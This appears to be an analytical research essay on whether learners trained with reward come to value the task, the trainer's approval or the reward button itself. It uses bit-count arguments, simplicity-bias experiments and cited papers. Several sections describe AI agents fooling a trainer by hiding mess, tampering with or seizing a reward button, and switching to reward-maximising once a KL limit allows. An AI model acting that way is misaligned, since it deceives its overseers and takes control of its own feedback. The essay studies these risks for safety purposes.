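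They also consider an agent that uses its feedback only as evidence about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. It assumes that people's wishes are fixed and that it can't change them. If this agent held the paper in front of the camera and saw the reward follow the paper, it wouldn't decide that people wanted paper. It would conclude that a reward it had produced itself revealed nothing about their wishes. Similarly, a schoolchild who alters a mark in the register and sees the school report change learns something about school reports, but doesn't conclude that the teachers wanted the register altered.

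Cohen's experiment refutes the distal model as a prediction of the reward that will arrive. That settles what the agent should do only if the agent aims to make reward arrive. An agent that treats feedback purely as evidence of people's wishes escapes this conclusion, but it needs a rule for how those wishes lead to feedback. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from its data, because it never observes the wishes themselves, so its designers have to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem when they tried to infer wishes from behaviour. The usual rule assumes that people give roughly rational feedback, and it doesn't cover feedback that the agent has tampered with.

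### Wanting the press

Without relying on any of these experiments, Byrnes argues in *Reward button alignment* that someone who wanted an advanced planner to care about a button on the wall could make it do so quite easily. He means the same kind of planner as in his argument about hiding the button, one that works roughly as he thinks the brain does. Because a conspicuous button press comes just before every reward, the planner's value function soon gives a high score to any plan that leads to a press.

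For the learner to settle on the button, the planner should already understand the world fairly well, and it has to be able to see the presses, for instance on a video feed. It also has to experience a few of them. Hearing about the button isn't enough, just as learning that a drug exists doesn't make someone addicted to it. Any other sources of reward, such as curiosity, have to be much weaker than the button or switched off.

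Byrnes thinks this would happen quickly. Someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book another table there and work out which bus to catch when the road is closed. Similarly, a few button presses should be enough to make the planner use all its existing skill to get more presses. Byrnes notes that his claim is compatible with Turner's, because Turner denied only that a learner would inevitably come to want the button.

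A planner like this can take on new chores without changing its goal. Clearing the table, sorting the post and watering the ferns were three ways of getting a press, and the trainer can add a fourth by promising to press the button for it. Byrnes compares this with training a dog, which needs a reward for each small step because nobody can explain the whole trick to it. His planner understands English, so its owner could give it $100,000 and promise a press if it turned the money into a billion dollars. The press would come after a year's delay, so that lawyers and accountants could check for anything illegal. The planner would do the work only because it trusted the owner to keep the promise, so the owner would need a record of keeping such promises.

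Byrnes calls the idea a terrible plan because the planner will seize the button as soon as it can. He argues that people may be tempted to try it and should understand how it would fail.

He also insists that wanting the press is different from wanting reward. Eating when hungry leads to reward in the brain, but a hungry person wants food. In the same way, the planner wants somebody to press the button, and it came to want this because a press leads to reward. If it found the wire behind the wall, a planner that wanted reward would have a reason to cut into the wall and send the pulse itself, but one that wanted the press would not, since this would produce the reward without the press. In Cohen's terms, the planner that wants the press has settled on one link in the chain and has no particular interest in the links closer to itself.

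A reader of the essay objected that addiction is a poor model for a learner settling so neatly on the button. Addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. A clever machine that grew attached to a button might treat the attachment as foreign to its other goals and remove it. It might also try to put itself into the state of mind that a press produces, or pursue some odd mixture of ideas that came up around the time of the presses.

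In reply to the first worry, Byrnes says that people want to stop wanting a drug because many other drives compete with it. His conditions call for switching those drives off before introducing the button, so nothing would compete with it. The planner would then be a bit like someone with clinical depression who no longer enjoys music or company.

Byrnes answers the other worries by saying that the planner keeps learning while it acts. Suppose it generalises wrongly and comes to value presses of other red buttons. When it presses one and gets no reward, its value function rates that plan lower. It will eventually learn that only a press of the real button is rewarding, and Byrnes doesn't expect this to take many attempts. A system that stopped learning when its training ended would never get this correction, and might keep pressing other red buttons indefinitely.

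This is a good reply to the suggestion that the planner will chase something that doesn't bring reward, but a weaker one to the possibility that it will find another source of reward. If the planner builds its own button and connects it to its reward channel, it will receive reward, and continued learning will strengthen the new habit. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and relies on security to prevent it, though he doesn't expect security to hold against a superintelligence.

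So the planner may value the press only until it tries something closer to the reward. Byrnes and Cohen differ on whether it will try. Cohen's agent puts the paper in front of the camera because it is unsure where reward comes from and finding out might gain it a lot of reward. Byrnes's planner judges the plan to open the wall by what it already values, like a person turning down an addictive drug, so it may leave the wire alone even if it knows what the wire would do.

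## Which hypothesis is simplest when the rewarded behaviours keep changing

A planner has no reason to test its button unless it finds the button a plausible explanation of its reward. A learner with a simplicity prior will find it plausible only if the button hypothesis isn't much longer than its rivals. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real learner, so the lengths in bits given below are illustrative and useful mainly for seeing which assumptions change the answer.

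### A dated list and a model of the trainer

Suppose the household robot has worked for 1,000 evenings, and every so often the trainer has stopped rewarding one chore and started rewarding another. The robot knows what it did each evening and tries to predict whether the trainer pressed the button. The most literal task hypothesis is a dated list: the table up to evening 90, the post up to evening 200, and so on. Allow 40 bits for the rule that defines each chore, enough to pick one rule out of about a trillion, and 10 bits for each switch date, since ten binary digits can number 1,024 evenings. A list of *m* chores then costs

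40*m* + 10(*m* − 1) = 50*m* − 10 bits

Three chores take 140 bits and ten take 490.

The alternative is a model of the trainer, which describes what this person counts as an orderly house and when they lose interest in a skill the robot has mastered. Suppose such a model takes 300 bits to build from nothing and predicts every press. Its length doesn't depend on the number of chores. The list takes 290 bits with six chores and 340 with seven, so the trainer model is shorter once there are seven.

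No model predicts a person perfectly. Suppose the trainer model mispredicts 5% of the evenings, or 50 in all. The robot could record the date of each mistake in 10 bits, but it needs fewer bits if it gives every prediction a probability of 95%. A correct prediction then takes 0.074 bits and a mistake takes 4.32, which adds about 286 bits over the whole record. The trainer model now takes 586 bits, so it is shorter than the list only when there are at least twelve chores, at which point the list takes 590 bits.

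The mistakes would probably cluster just after each switch, before the robot had detected the change, so more switches would mean more mistakes. If the mistakes after each switch add 20 bits, roughly what five wrong predictions add, the trainer model is shorter than the list from ten chores onward. If they add 50 bits, as much as a new list entry, it never becomes shorter. To have an advantage over the list, a model of the trainer therefore has to predict a good part of what the trainer will reward next, not just catch up after each change.

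Some kinds of change also take fewer bits to list than others. If the trainer switches chores at equal intervals, the list can state the interval once, and the error-free trainer model becomes shorter than the list at eight chores instead of seven. If the same three chores recur, each switch adds a date plus one bit to identify which of the other two chores is back. After 30 switches the list is about 450 bits long, even though it contains only three different chores.

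A simplicity prior doubles the odds in favour of the shorter hypothesis for every bit of difference in length. With six chores, the list is 10 bits shorter than the error-free trainer model, so the learner favours the list by about 1,000 to one. With seven, the trainer model is 40 bits shorter, and the learner favours it by about a trillion to one. One new chore shouldn't change anyone's mind that much. The odds are this extreme because we treat the trainer model's 300 bits as exact, although that is the least certain number in the calculation. If the trainer model took 3,000 bits, it would be shorter than the list only with 61 or more chores.

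### What the learner already knows

A robot built on a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people before its first evening of work, so it only has to pick out "this person's approval" from what it already represents instead of building a model of the trainer from nothing. Twenty bits would be enough to pick one item out of about a million. An error-free hypothesis of that length is shorter than the list even when there is only one chore. If the hypothesis mispredicts 5% of evenings, though, it takes 306 bits and is shorter only when there are at least seven chores, because the mistakes add about as many bits as the prior knowledge saved.

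A robot can also learn about housework from reading. If it already has a concept of a clear table, the rule for that chore might take 10 bits instead of 40, and the whole list 20*m* − 10. The familiar but imperfectly predicted trainer would then be the shorter explanation only once there were sixteen chores. Prior knowledge favours the evaluator hypothesis only when the learner knows more about evaluators than about the tasks being evaluated.

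The trainer could also leave a note each evening with instructions. The rule "reward comes when the robot has followed the note" might take 60 bits to state, however many chores there are. This is still a task hypothesis, because it depends on the work and the note, not on the trainer's opinion.

| Explanation | Cost in bits | Shorter than the dated list from |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer modelled from nothing, no mistakes | 300 | 7 chores |
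| Trainer modelled from nothing, 5% mistakes | 586 | 12 chores |
| Familiar trainer, no mistakes | 20 | 1 chore |
| Familiar trainer, 5% mistakes | 306 | 7 chores |
| "Do what was asked" | 60 | 2 chores |

A list of the rewarded behaviours is the shortest explanation for a learner that knows little and has seen few changes. After many changes without instructions, an explanation that refers to the trainer is shorter. If there are readable instructions, it is hard to find a shorter explanation than "do what was asked". An explanation that refers to a familiar trainer is shorter than one that refers to the note only if the robot mispredicts at most four evenings in 1,000, because five mistakes already bring its length to about 65 bits.

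The figure of 60 bits applies only if the robot can already read. If it has to learn separately which chore each note refers to, it still needs a 40-bit rule for every chore, and the notes only save it from having to specify the dates.

The 20 bits also specify only the trainer's approval, which the robot can observe and predict. What the trainer would want if fully informed is harder to pick out because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, behaviour alone doesn't show which choices were errors. In one experiment they mention, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people's wishes would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person's view can change with the order of the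 questions. A learner that prefers shorter hypotheses will therefore tend to settle on approval as its explanation of the rewards.

### Presses won by fooling the trainer

So far the trainer has always been right about the work, so "the robot did what the note asked" and "the trainer believes the robot did what the note asked" fit the record of presses equally well. The belief version takes 80 bits to describe instead of 60, because it needs everything in the truth version plus a pointer to the trainer. The learner therefore favours the truth version by about a million to one.

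Suppose the robot sometimes hides the mess and gets a press. The truth version predicts no press on that evening, so it needs an exception, and specifying the date adds about 10 bits. The belief version predicts the press and needs no exception. After two such evenings the versions are equally likely, and after a third the odds favour the belief version by about 1,000 to one. The more careful trainer in the earlier example missed three in 1,000. With 30 such evenings, each exception takes fewer bits, because the learner can lower its confidence in every prediction, but together the exceptions still add about 190 bits.

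The truth version could avoid a growing list of exceptions by adding a general clause, such as "or the room looks tidy from the door". Once there are five exceptions, this 40-bit clause is shorter than a list of their dates. But the clause describes what the trainer can see, so the amended hypothesis is effectively the belief version.

As in Cotra's argument, only predictable mistakes have this effect, because both versions need the same exceptions to account for absent-minded presses. These mistakes must also appear in the record. A robot that has never hidden anything has no evidence against the truth version, which keeps its 20-bit advantage however gullible the trainer is.

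### What the button adds

If the robot can see the button and only has to predict reward a moment after the press, "Reward comes when the button goes down" is much shorter than any of the explanations in the table, and it predicts every reward correctly. But the robot has to decide what to do before the trainer comes in, so it needs to forecast the press. If it knows only that the trainer presses on about three evenings out of four, it needs about 811 bits to record whether there was a press on each of the 1,000 evenings, which is more than any explanation in the table needs.

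To do better, the button hypothesis has to model what makes the trainer press, and the belief version already includes such a model. The full button hypothesis is then something like "the trainer presses when they believe the robot did what the note asked, and reward comes from the press". This adds one causal link to the belief version, which we can estimate at 5 bits because the robot already represents the button as an object in the hall. The third assumption in Cohen's interview with Hear This Idea, that the explanation near the learner isn't vastly less plausible than the distant one, holds easily here.

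If the robot fools the trainer on three evenings and then hits the button with its elbow on an evening when it has done no work, the totals in bits change like this:

| Reward depends on | Honest record | After three fooled presses | After one elbow press as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doing what the note asked | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| The trainer believing that it did | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| The button going down | 85 | 85 | 85 |

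The elbow press turns odds of 32:1 for the belief hypothesis into odds of 32:1 for the button hypothesis. An evening when the trainer approves but the phone rings before they can press would have a similar effect, provided the robot heard the phone. Without any such event, the two hypotheses stay 5 bits apart indefinitely.

Each new chore lengthens the dated list by 50 bits and adds nothing to any row of this table. Variety in the rewarded behaviour is therefore strong evidence against separate rules for separate chores, but it gives no reason to prefer the trainer's belief to the button, or either of them to a general rule about doing what was asked. Those choices depend on the few evenings when the work, the trainer's belief and the button don't all match.

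### The language that does the counting

Changing the language can easily reverse a margin of 5 bits. In a language made for electricians, "button" might be one symbol and "approval" might take a page of definitions, while in a language made for novelists the reverse might be true.

For a learner that only predicts, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that when the data follow a definite computable pattern, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. If a language shortened the dated list by 200 bits relative to the trainer model, four more chores would cancel that advantage. But data can correct a bias from the language only when the hypotheses make different predictions. On ordinary evenings, the belief and button hypotheses predict the same presses, so a thousand more such evenings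 would leave a 5-bit bias unchanged.

A learner that chooses its own actions may never see the evidence that would correct it, like the robot that never touches the button because it expects to lose all future rewards. The same paper proves that a badly chosen language can make an agent stick to any computable behaviour in this way. The language only has to describe briefly enough a world that matches the ordinary one until the agent departs from that behaviour, and then never gives reward again. AIXI will then keep to the behaviour as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so.

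*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method can alleviate this problem. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts on it for a while. The household robot would occasionally spend an evening acting on the button hypothesis. Cohen expects an advanced agent to run this experiment, and the result would support that hypothesis. Exploration therefore makes the robot's conclusion depend less on the language, but it does so by giving the robot evidence for the button hypothesis.

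A principled way to choose the language would help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only languages that need a short translator to and from a reference language, but points out that somebody still has to choose the reference. Armstrong and Mindermann use a looser standard, under which a reasonable language can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a set of wishes, in few bits. A standard like this rules out a language with a one-symbol word for "table until evening 90, then post", but it doesn't settle a 5-bit difference between two ordinary concepts.

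### Charging for running time

Description length takes no account of how long a program runs, and a model of the trainer may be much slower than a list. A *speed prior* penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In the version that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, a program ℓ bits long that runs for *t* steps gets a weight of

2<sup>−ℓ</sup> / *t*

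Under a prior that penalises both program length and running time, doubling a program's running time lowers its prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length. A learner using this prior still provably predicts well. If a reasonably fast program produces the data without randomness, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the record.

This penalty is mild. If the trainer model runs a million times slower than the list, the penalty adds 20 bits. A trainer model built from nothing and free of mistakes then totals 320 bits, which is still shorter than the list once there are seven or more chores. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalises running time even less relative to length, because one extra bit of program counts as much as quadrupling the running time.

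Running time can also count against the belief version of the note rule, because predicting what the trainer will think takes extra computation. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a similar difference would favour an honest reporter. If the extra computation makes the belief version a thousand times slower, the penalty is 10 bits, so a single press by a fooled trainer cancels the other version's advantage.

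A harsher rule adds the number of steps itself, rather than its logarithm, to the length. A simulation that needed a million extra steps would then count as a million bits longer, and the dated list would be shorter however often the chores changed. Armstrong and Mindermann considered both kinds of penalty and found that neither can separate a person's wishes from their mistakes, because the explanation in which the person has no wishes runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. A large enough penalty on steps might therefore keep a learner on the task, but it wouldn't lead the learner to what the trainer would want if fully informed.

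### Short descriptions of reward-seeking

A policy has a length too. A policy made of separate habits gets longer with every new chore, much as the dated list does, while "work out what will bring the most reward and do that" stays the same length. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this difference to argue against a common safety measure in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. They usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would expect to get that the trained model, rather than the base model, was choosing the actions. They hope that a model close to an imitation of decent people won't do anything those people would never do.

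The 2024 paper imagines an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave and weights each by the simplicity prior. Take any one of these explanations and add a clause: "until event *E* happens, after which find a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, and follow it." If *E* has never happened, the original and the amended explanation have made identical predictions, so no amount of data has favoured either. This is *grue* again, with people in place of emeralds. The amended explanation has lost credence only through its extra length, which is at most

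Δ = *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*vξ*) + *d*

*K* is the length of the shortest program for each item. *U* is the quantity to maximise, and its program is very short if *U* is just the sum of the rewards. *vξ*, a number the search uses, is the target value multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant *d* covers the code for the search. The policy the search finds may be very complicated, but a few lines of code can specify it as the result of a search, without writing it out.

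The imitator must therefore give the amended explanation at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the credence of the original. If Δ were 100 bits, this minimum would be less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup>, and the imitator would practically never behave this way by itself. But an agent that is looking for reward can wait for *E* and then switch to the reward-seeking policy, which adds at most about Δ bits of divergence. The developers' limit prevents the switch only if it is tighter than that. More training data hardly helps, since the bound doesn't depend on the amount of data. Extra data helps only by including more simple events, which can then no longer serve as *E*, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

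The argument concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. It requires *E* to be simple and unprecedented, and the agent to be capable enough to find a policy that earns nearly maximal reward. The result is dangerous only if such policies involve something like seizing control of the reward. The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner will settle on reward-seeking because it is short. "Do what was asked" is also short, and in the proof something outside the imitator is already searching for reward.

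Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a student's replies sounded, and they limited its total divergence from the base model. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing, and it used much of its permitted divergence early on to establish this pattern. Under the tighter of two limits, the teacher could adopt only behaviour that the base model had at least a roughly one in 22,000 chance of producing. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the teacher trained under the looser limit about 89% of the time.

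This supports the claim that an optimiser can exploit an imitator's reluctance to rule out simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether policies that earn nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximise reward, since silence is easy to describe whether or not anyone rewards it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

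## Which hypotheses neural networks find simple

The bit counts assumed a learner that gives an explanation ℓ bits long a prior probability proportional to 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Nobody writes that rule into a neural network, and training only changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. We need experiments to find out whether the trained network behaves as if it had a simplicity prior, and the answer depends partly on what "simple" means.

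### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the bias in untrained networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They filled a network with random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer, with two layers of 40 units in between. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function completely. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such strings, about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and the network can produce almost all of them.

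A few functions came up again and again, whereas the same one would practically never come up twice if every function were equally likely. Their frequencies closely fitted a curve on which the *r*-th most common function has a probability of 1/(*r* × 128 ln 2). On that curve, the most common function appears about 1.1% of the time and the rarest less than once in 10<sup>40</sup> samples, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

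The common functions were also the simple ones. Valle Pérez and his co-authors mainly measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores very low and a string of coin flips scores high. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

The household robot fits this set-up quite well. Suppose it has seven inputs. Five record whether the table is clear, the post is sorted, the ferns are wet, the button is down and the trainer is at home, and the other two together give the week. A reward hypothesis is then one of the 2<sup>128</sup> functions of these inputs. "The button is down" and "the table is clear" each copy one input, so if all the inputs get random weights in the same way, the two functions are equally likely by symmetry. "Table in week one,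 post in week two, ferns in week three" depends on five inputs, so it should come up much less often. Changing the chores therefore counts against the task hypothesis, as it did in the bit calculation, but only because the button has an input of its own. If the network had to find the button in a photograph of the hall, "the button is down" would no longer just copy one input.

### How strong the bias is

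In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias to test whether it helps networks learn. They did this by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common in networks with a certain type of unit. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the test. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and those with the weak bias did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

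Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average one. That wasn't enough to favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If the probability of each function falls like 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If it falls only like 2<sup>−0.9*K*</sup>, the network is about a thousand times as likely to produce a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. The strong bias nearly cancelled the growth, so it closely resembled the 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> rule in the theory.

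Lempel-Ziv complexity measures repetition, whereas the theory measures the length of the shortest program. The digits of π have high Lempel-Ziv complexity, although a short program can print them. "Find the behaviour that earns the most reward and do that" is also a short program with complicated results, and a simulation of the trainer might be another. The experiments give no reason to think that either would be simple for a small network. Christiano expected a search for short programs and a search for small circuits to produce different results, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer is more like a circuit.

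Random weights also don't show what training does. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a version of gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same data from different starting points, and counted how often training reached each function. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. The two agreed closely on several datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The researchers concluded that the bias comes mainly from how weights map to functions, with SGD making smaller differences.

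Engineers can change what a network finds simple by changing its design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes learning new activation functions, the rules by which units respond to their inputs, and identifies tasks where a standard design's bias is not the best one. It is less clear how far this applies to language models. The 2025 paper on Occam's razor studied networks trained to classify labelled examples, and it suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that training introduces.

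### Huskies, wolves and snow

Suppose every husky in a collection of dog photographs is standing on snow and no other dog is. The rules "huskies are the thick-coated dogs with wolfish faces" and "huskies are the pictures with a white lower half" both sort the collection perfectly. Even a person who had never seen a husky would find the second rule absurd, because people expect the name of a breed to refer to the dog. If a network is trained only on these photographs, nothing in its training data shows that the label refers to the dog, and a patch of white is easier to detect than a breed.

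*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a well-known experiment with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The researchers chose 20 training photographs in which all the wolves were on snow and none of the huskies were. They trained a simple classifier on features from an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

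The researchers made a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. After seeing which parts of each picture had determined the answer, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment shows that features learned from many other photographs don't prevent a network from mistakenly relying on the background when the new examples fit either choice. It doesn't show how often networks make this mistake in ordinary use.

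### Using only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that when several features predict the right answer, networks often use only the simplest, even though using all of them would make a network more reliable if one feature later failed. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the two classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the low values belong to one class and all the high values to the other, while classes that alternate in five bands require four.

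In one experiment, each example had one simple feature and 249 banded ones, and any one of the 250 was enough to get every answer right. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features between examples so that those features no longer predicted the answer. Shuffling all 249 banded features didn't affect how well the network separated the classes, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to guessing. When the simple feature was missing, networks reached 100% accuracy with the banded ones, so the banded features weren't too hard to learn.

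The same thing happened with pictures made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In another test, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it gave the right answer only 95% of the time and each banded feature was always right. They got about 95% of new examples right. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. A robot could treat its trainer's mistakes the same way, by keeping the rule "put things away" and memorising the evenings when the trainer pressed the button for the rug.

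These results come from data that the researchers constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In a real kitchen, for example, it is hard to say whether "the table is clear" is one feature or several hundred.

### When a better rule is worth learning

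More data can make a network stop using a simple rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's shape was a reliable clue. Its colour was an easier clue, but it worked only because of how the researchers had mixed the data. A watermark at the edge of the picture could predict the answer better than the shape, but only for a network that had learned many patterns.

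Marty and colleagues gave each rule an expected description length of

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the cost of the rule, *N* is the number of examples and *D* is the number of bits the rule wastes on each example by predicting imperfectly. They measured *L* by training a network on one clue at a time and adding up how much worse its predictions were while it was still learning. A simple rule, in this sense, is one that the network learns quickly. This avoids having to choose a language for the descriptions, because the cost depends on the network itself. "Grue" is more complex than "green" for a network that needs more examples to learn it.

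A network should switch from a simple rule to a more complex one when the better fit to the examples outweighs the added complexity. Across versions of the task, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones, although the networks switched gradually.

For example, suppose the household trainer usually turns off the kitchen light on good evenings. A small reward model might need 20 bits to learn "the light is off" and 0.2 extra bits each evening it uses that rule. If learning to recognise finished chores takes 420 bits, the better rule uses fewer bits in total only after 2,000 evenings. If earlier training has reduced the 420 bits to 60, this happens after 200 evenings. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining similarly reduces the bits needed to learn a complex rule before the new examples arrive, but they did not test this.

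More data can also make things worse. In the watermark experiment, networks relied most on the digit's shape when they had a moderate number of examples, and moved to the watermark when they had more. In the household, the equivalent of the watermark is knowing when the trainer will look under the rug. A robot might begin with "put things away" because it is simpler, and later learn the more complicated rule because it predicts a few more presses. This supports Cotra's worry about predictable mistakes. But the networks that kept the 95% feature had enough data to learn a perfect rule and didn't, which supports the opposite expectation. It isn't clear which result is the better guide to a reward model, let alone to a policy that has to discover the rug trick by trying it.

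### A simple rule may still be wrong

Critics doubt that simplicity explains why networks do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems are about classes of models. If a learner's class of models is small enough, its results on the training data are probably a good guide to its results on new data from the same source, even if every model in the class is complicated. Modern networks don't fit the theory, because they can learn random labels almost perfectly, so their class of models is clearly enormous.

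In newer explanations, the network picks a simple model from that enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model with success on new data. They doubt that one exists, since changing the encoding can make a short description long. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method.

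This criticism doesn't affect the measurements. Random networks produce repetitive functions more often than irregular ones, whether or not that explains why neural networks succeed. But it does undermine the inference that a hypothesis is probably right because the network settled on it for its simplicity. Week four also differs from the first three weeks in the respects that matter, so even the classical theorems wouldn't apply to it.

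### The three hypotheses in two kinds of network

Experiments have measured which functions small networks produce and which clues they use. Nobody has used these methods to compare the task, evaluator and button hypotheses, so the entries below are inferences.

| Reward depends on | Small network trained from scratch | Network pretrained on human text |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Easy if one visible clue is enough, harder with each new chore | Easy, especially if an instruction names the chore |
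| The evaluator | Hard, except through clues such as a smile | Approval is easy, the informed wish much less so |
| The button | Very easy if the network sees the press, otherwise only through things that come before it | Easy to represent, but a forecast also needs an account of what causes presses |

A small network starts with no concept of a trainer, a chore or a button. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that networks trained from scratch often use shallow heuristics and fail to combine what they know in new ways. If the network's input shows the button going down just before the reward, the experiments with banded features suggest that the network may learn nothing about the chores. If the button is out of sight, the network will probably predict reward from something like a bare tabletop. This would be a crude form of the task hypothesis, and the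 rug trick would satisfy it. The network is unlikely to work out what the trainer believes, because it would have to learn what a person is from a few hundred presses.

A network pretrained on human text has already had to predict how teachers mark essays, how customers complain and what people do when given instructions. It should therefore need few examples to learn "the user got what they asked for" or "the grader will like this". The text also describes people who cheat on tests and, as Turner noted, AIs that seek reward. Pretraining probably makes all three hypotheses much simpler for the network and narrows the differences in simplicity between them, but this doesn't tell us which is simplest. Pretraining also makes the husky mistake less likely where the training text shows what people usually mean.

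Varying the chores should push either kind of network away from learning separate habits. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites a finding by Kawata and colleagues about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer trained on data with low diversity learned a shortcut based on an item's position, while one trained on more diverse data learned to search the text for matching content, which also worked on unfamiliar data. By analogy, a robot with enough different chores should learn to read the note on the fridge instead of learning to tend the ferns on Tuesdays. As in the bit calculation, though, variety doesn't help to choose between general rules.

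The trainer and the button stay the same while the chores change, and fine-tuning can make a language model sensitive to whatever stays the same. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts. It found a constant trace of the texts' shared subject inside the models, and suggested that the trace's constant presence helped them predict those texts. These models were trained by imitation, and training by reward may work differently. The trainer's presence doesn't help a reward model predict reward, because the trainer is there on good and bad evenings alike. On Turner's account of reward, a policy might still pick up a habit of thinking about the trainer.

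The method that Marty and colleagues used could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Researchers could build three sets of records from evenings like those in week four. The reward would depend on the finished chore in one set, the trainer's belief in another and the button in the third. The researchers could then train copies of the same network on each set and add up the prediction errors each copy made while learning. The totals would measure each hypothesis's complexity for that network in bits, and running the test before and after pretraining would show which totals pretraining reduced most.

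## What trained reward models and policies have mistaken for the goal

Several groups have run similar tests, though nobody has run that exact one. They trained a learner on data that fitted two explanations, then changed the circumstances so that the explanations implied different behavior, and watched what the learner did.

### The brake light

In imitation learning, a network studies recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's next action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of how this goes wrong. Two copies of a network learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is covered for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both copies learn to predict the expert's braking, but only the copy that can't see the dashboard drives well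 on the road, because the other brakes only when the light is on.

The rule of braking when the dashboard's brake light is on works on the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. It fails on the road because the light stays off until the network brakes. The dashboard gave the network more information but made it drive worse, because that information was a record of the previous action, which predicts the next action well only while the expert is choosing both.

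The same thing happened in experiments on five control tasks, where the researchers added the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a number on the screen. With the number, the network predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than without it, but played worse. They also cite results from a driving simulation in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though these results varied widely.

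De Haan and colleagues used experiments to find which variables the expert was responding to. The expert might be responding to any subset of the *n* input variables, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidate explanations. The researchers trained one network that could act on any subset, then searched for the right one. They either let the network act on different subsets and compared the total rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates' actions differed most. The search gives each variable its own weight, so ten variables need about ten estimates even though they have 1,024 subsets.

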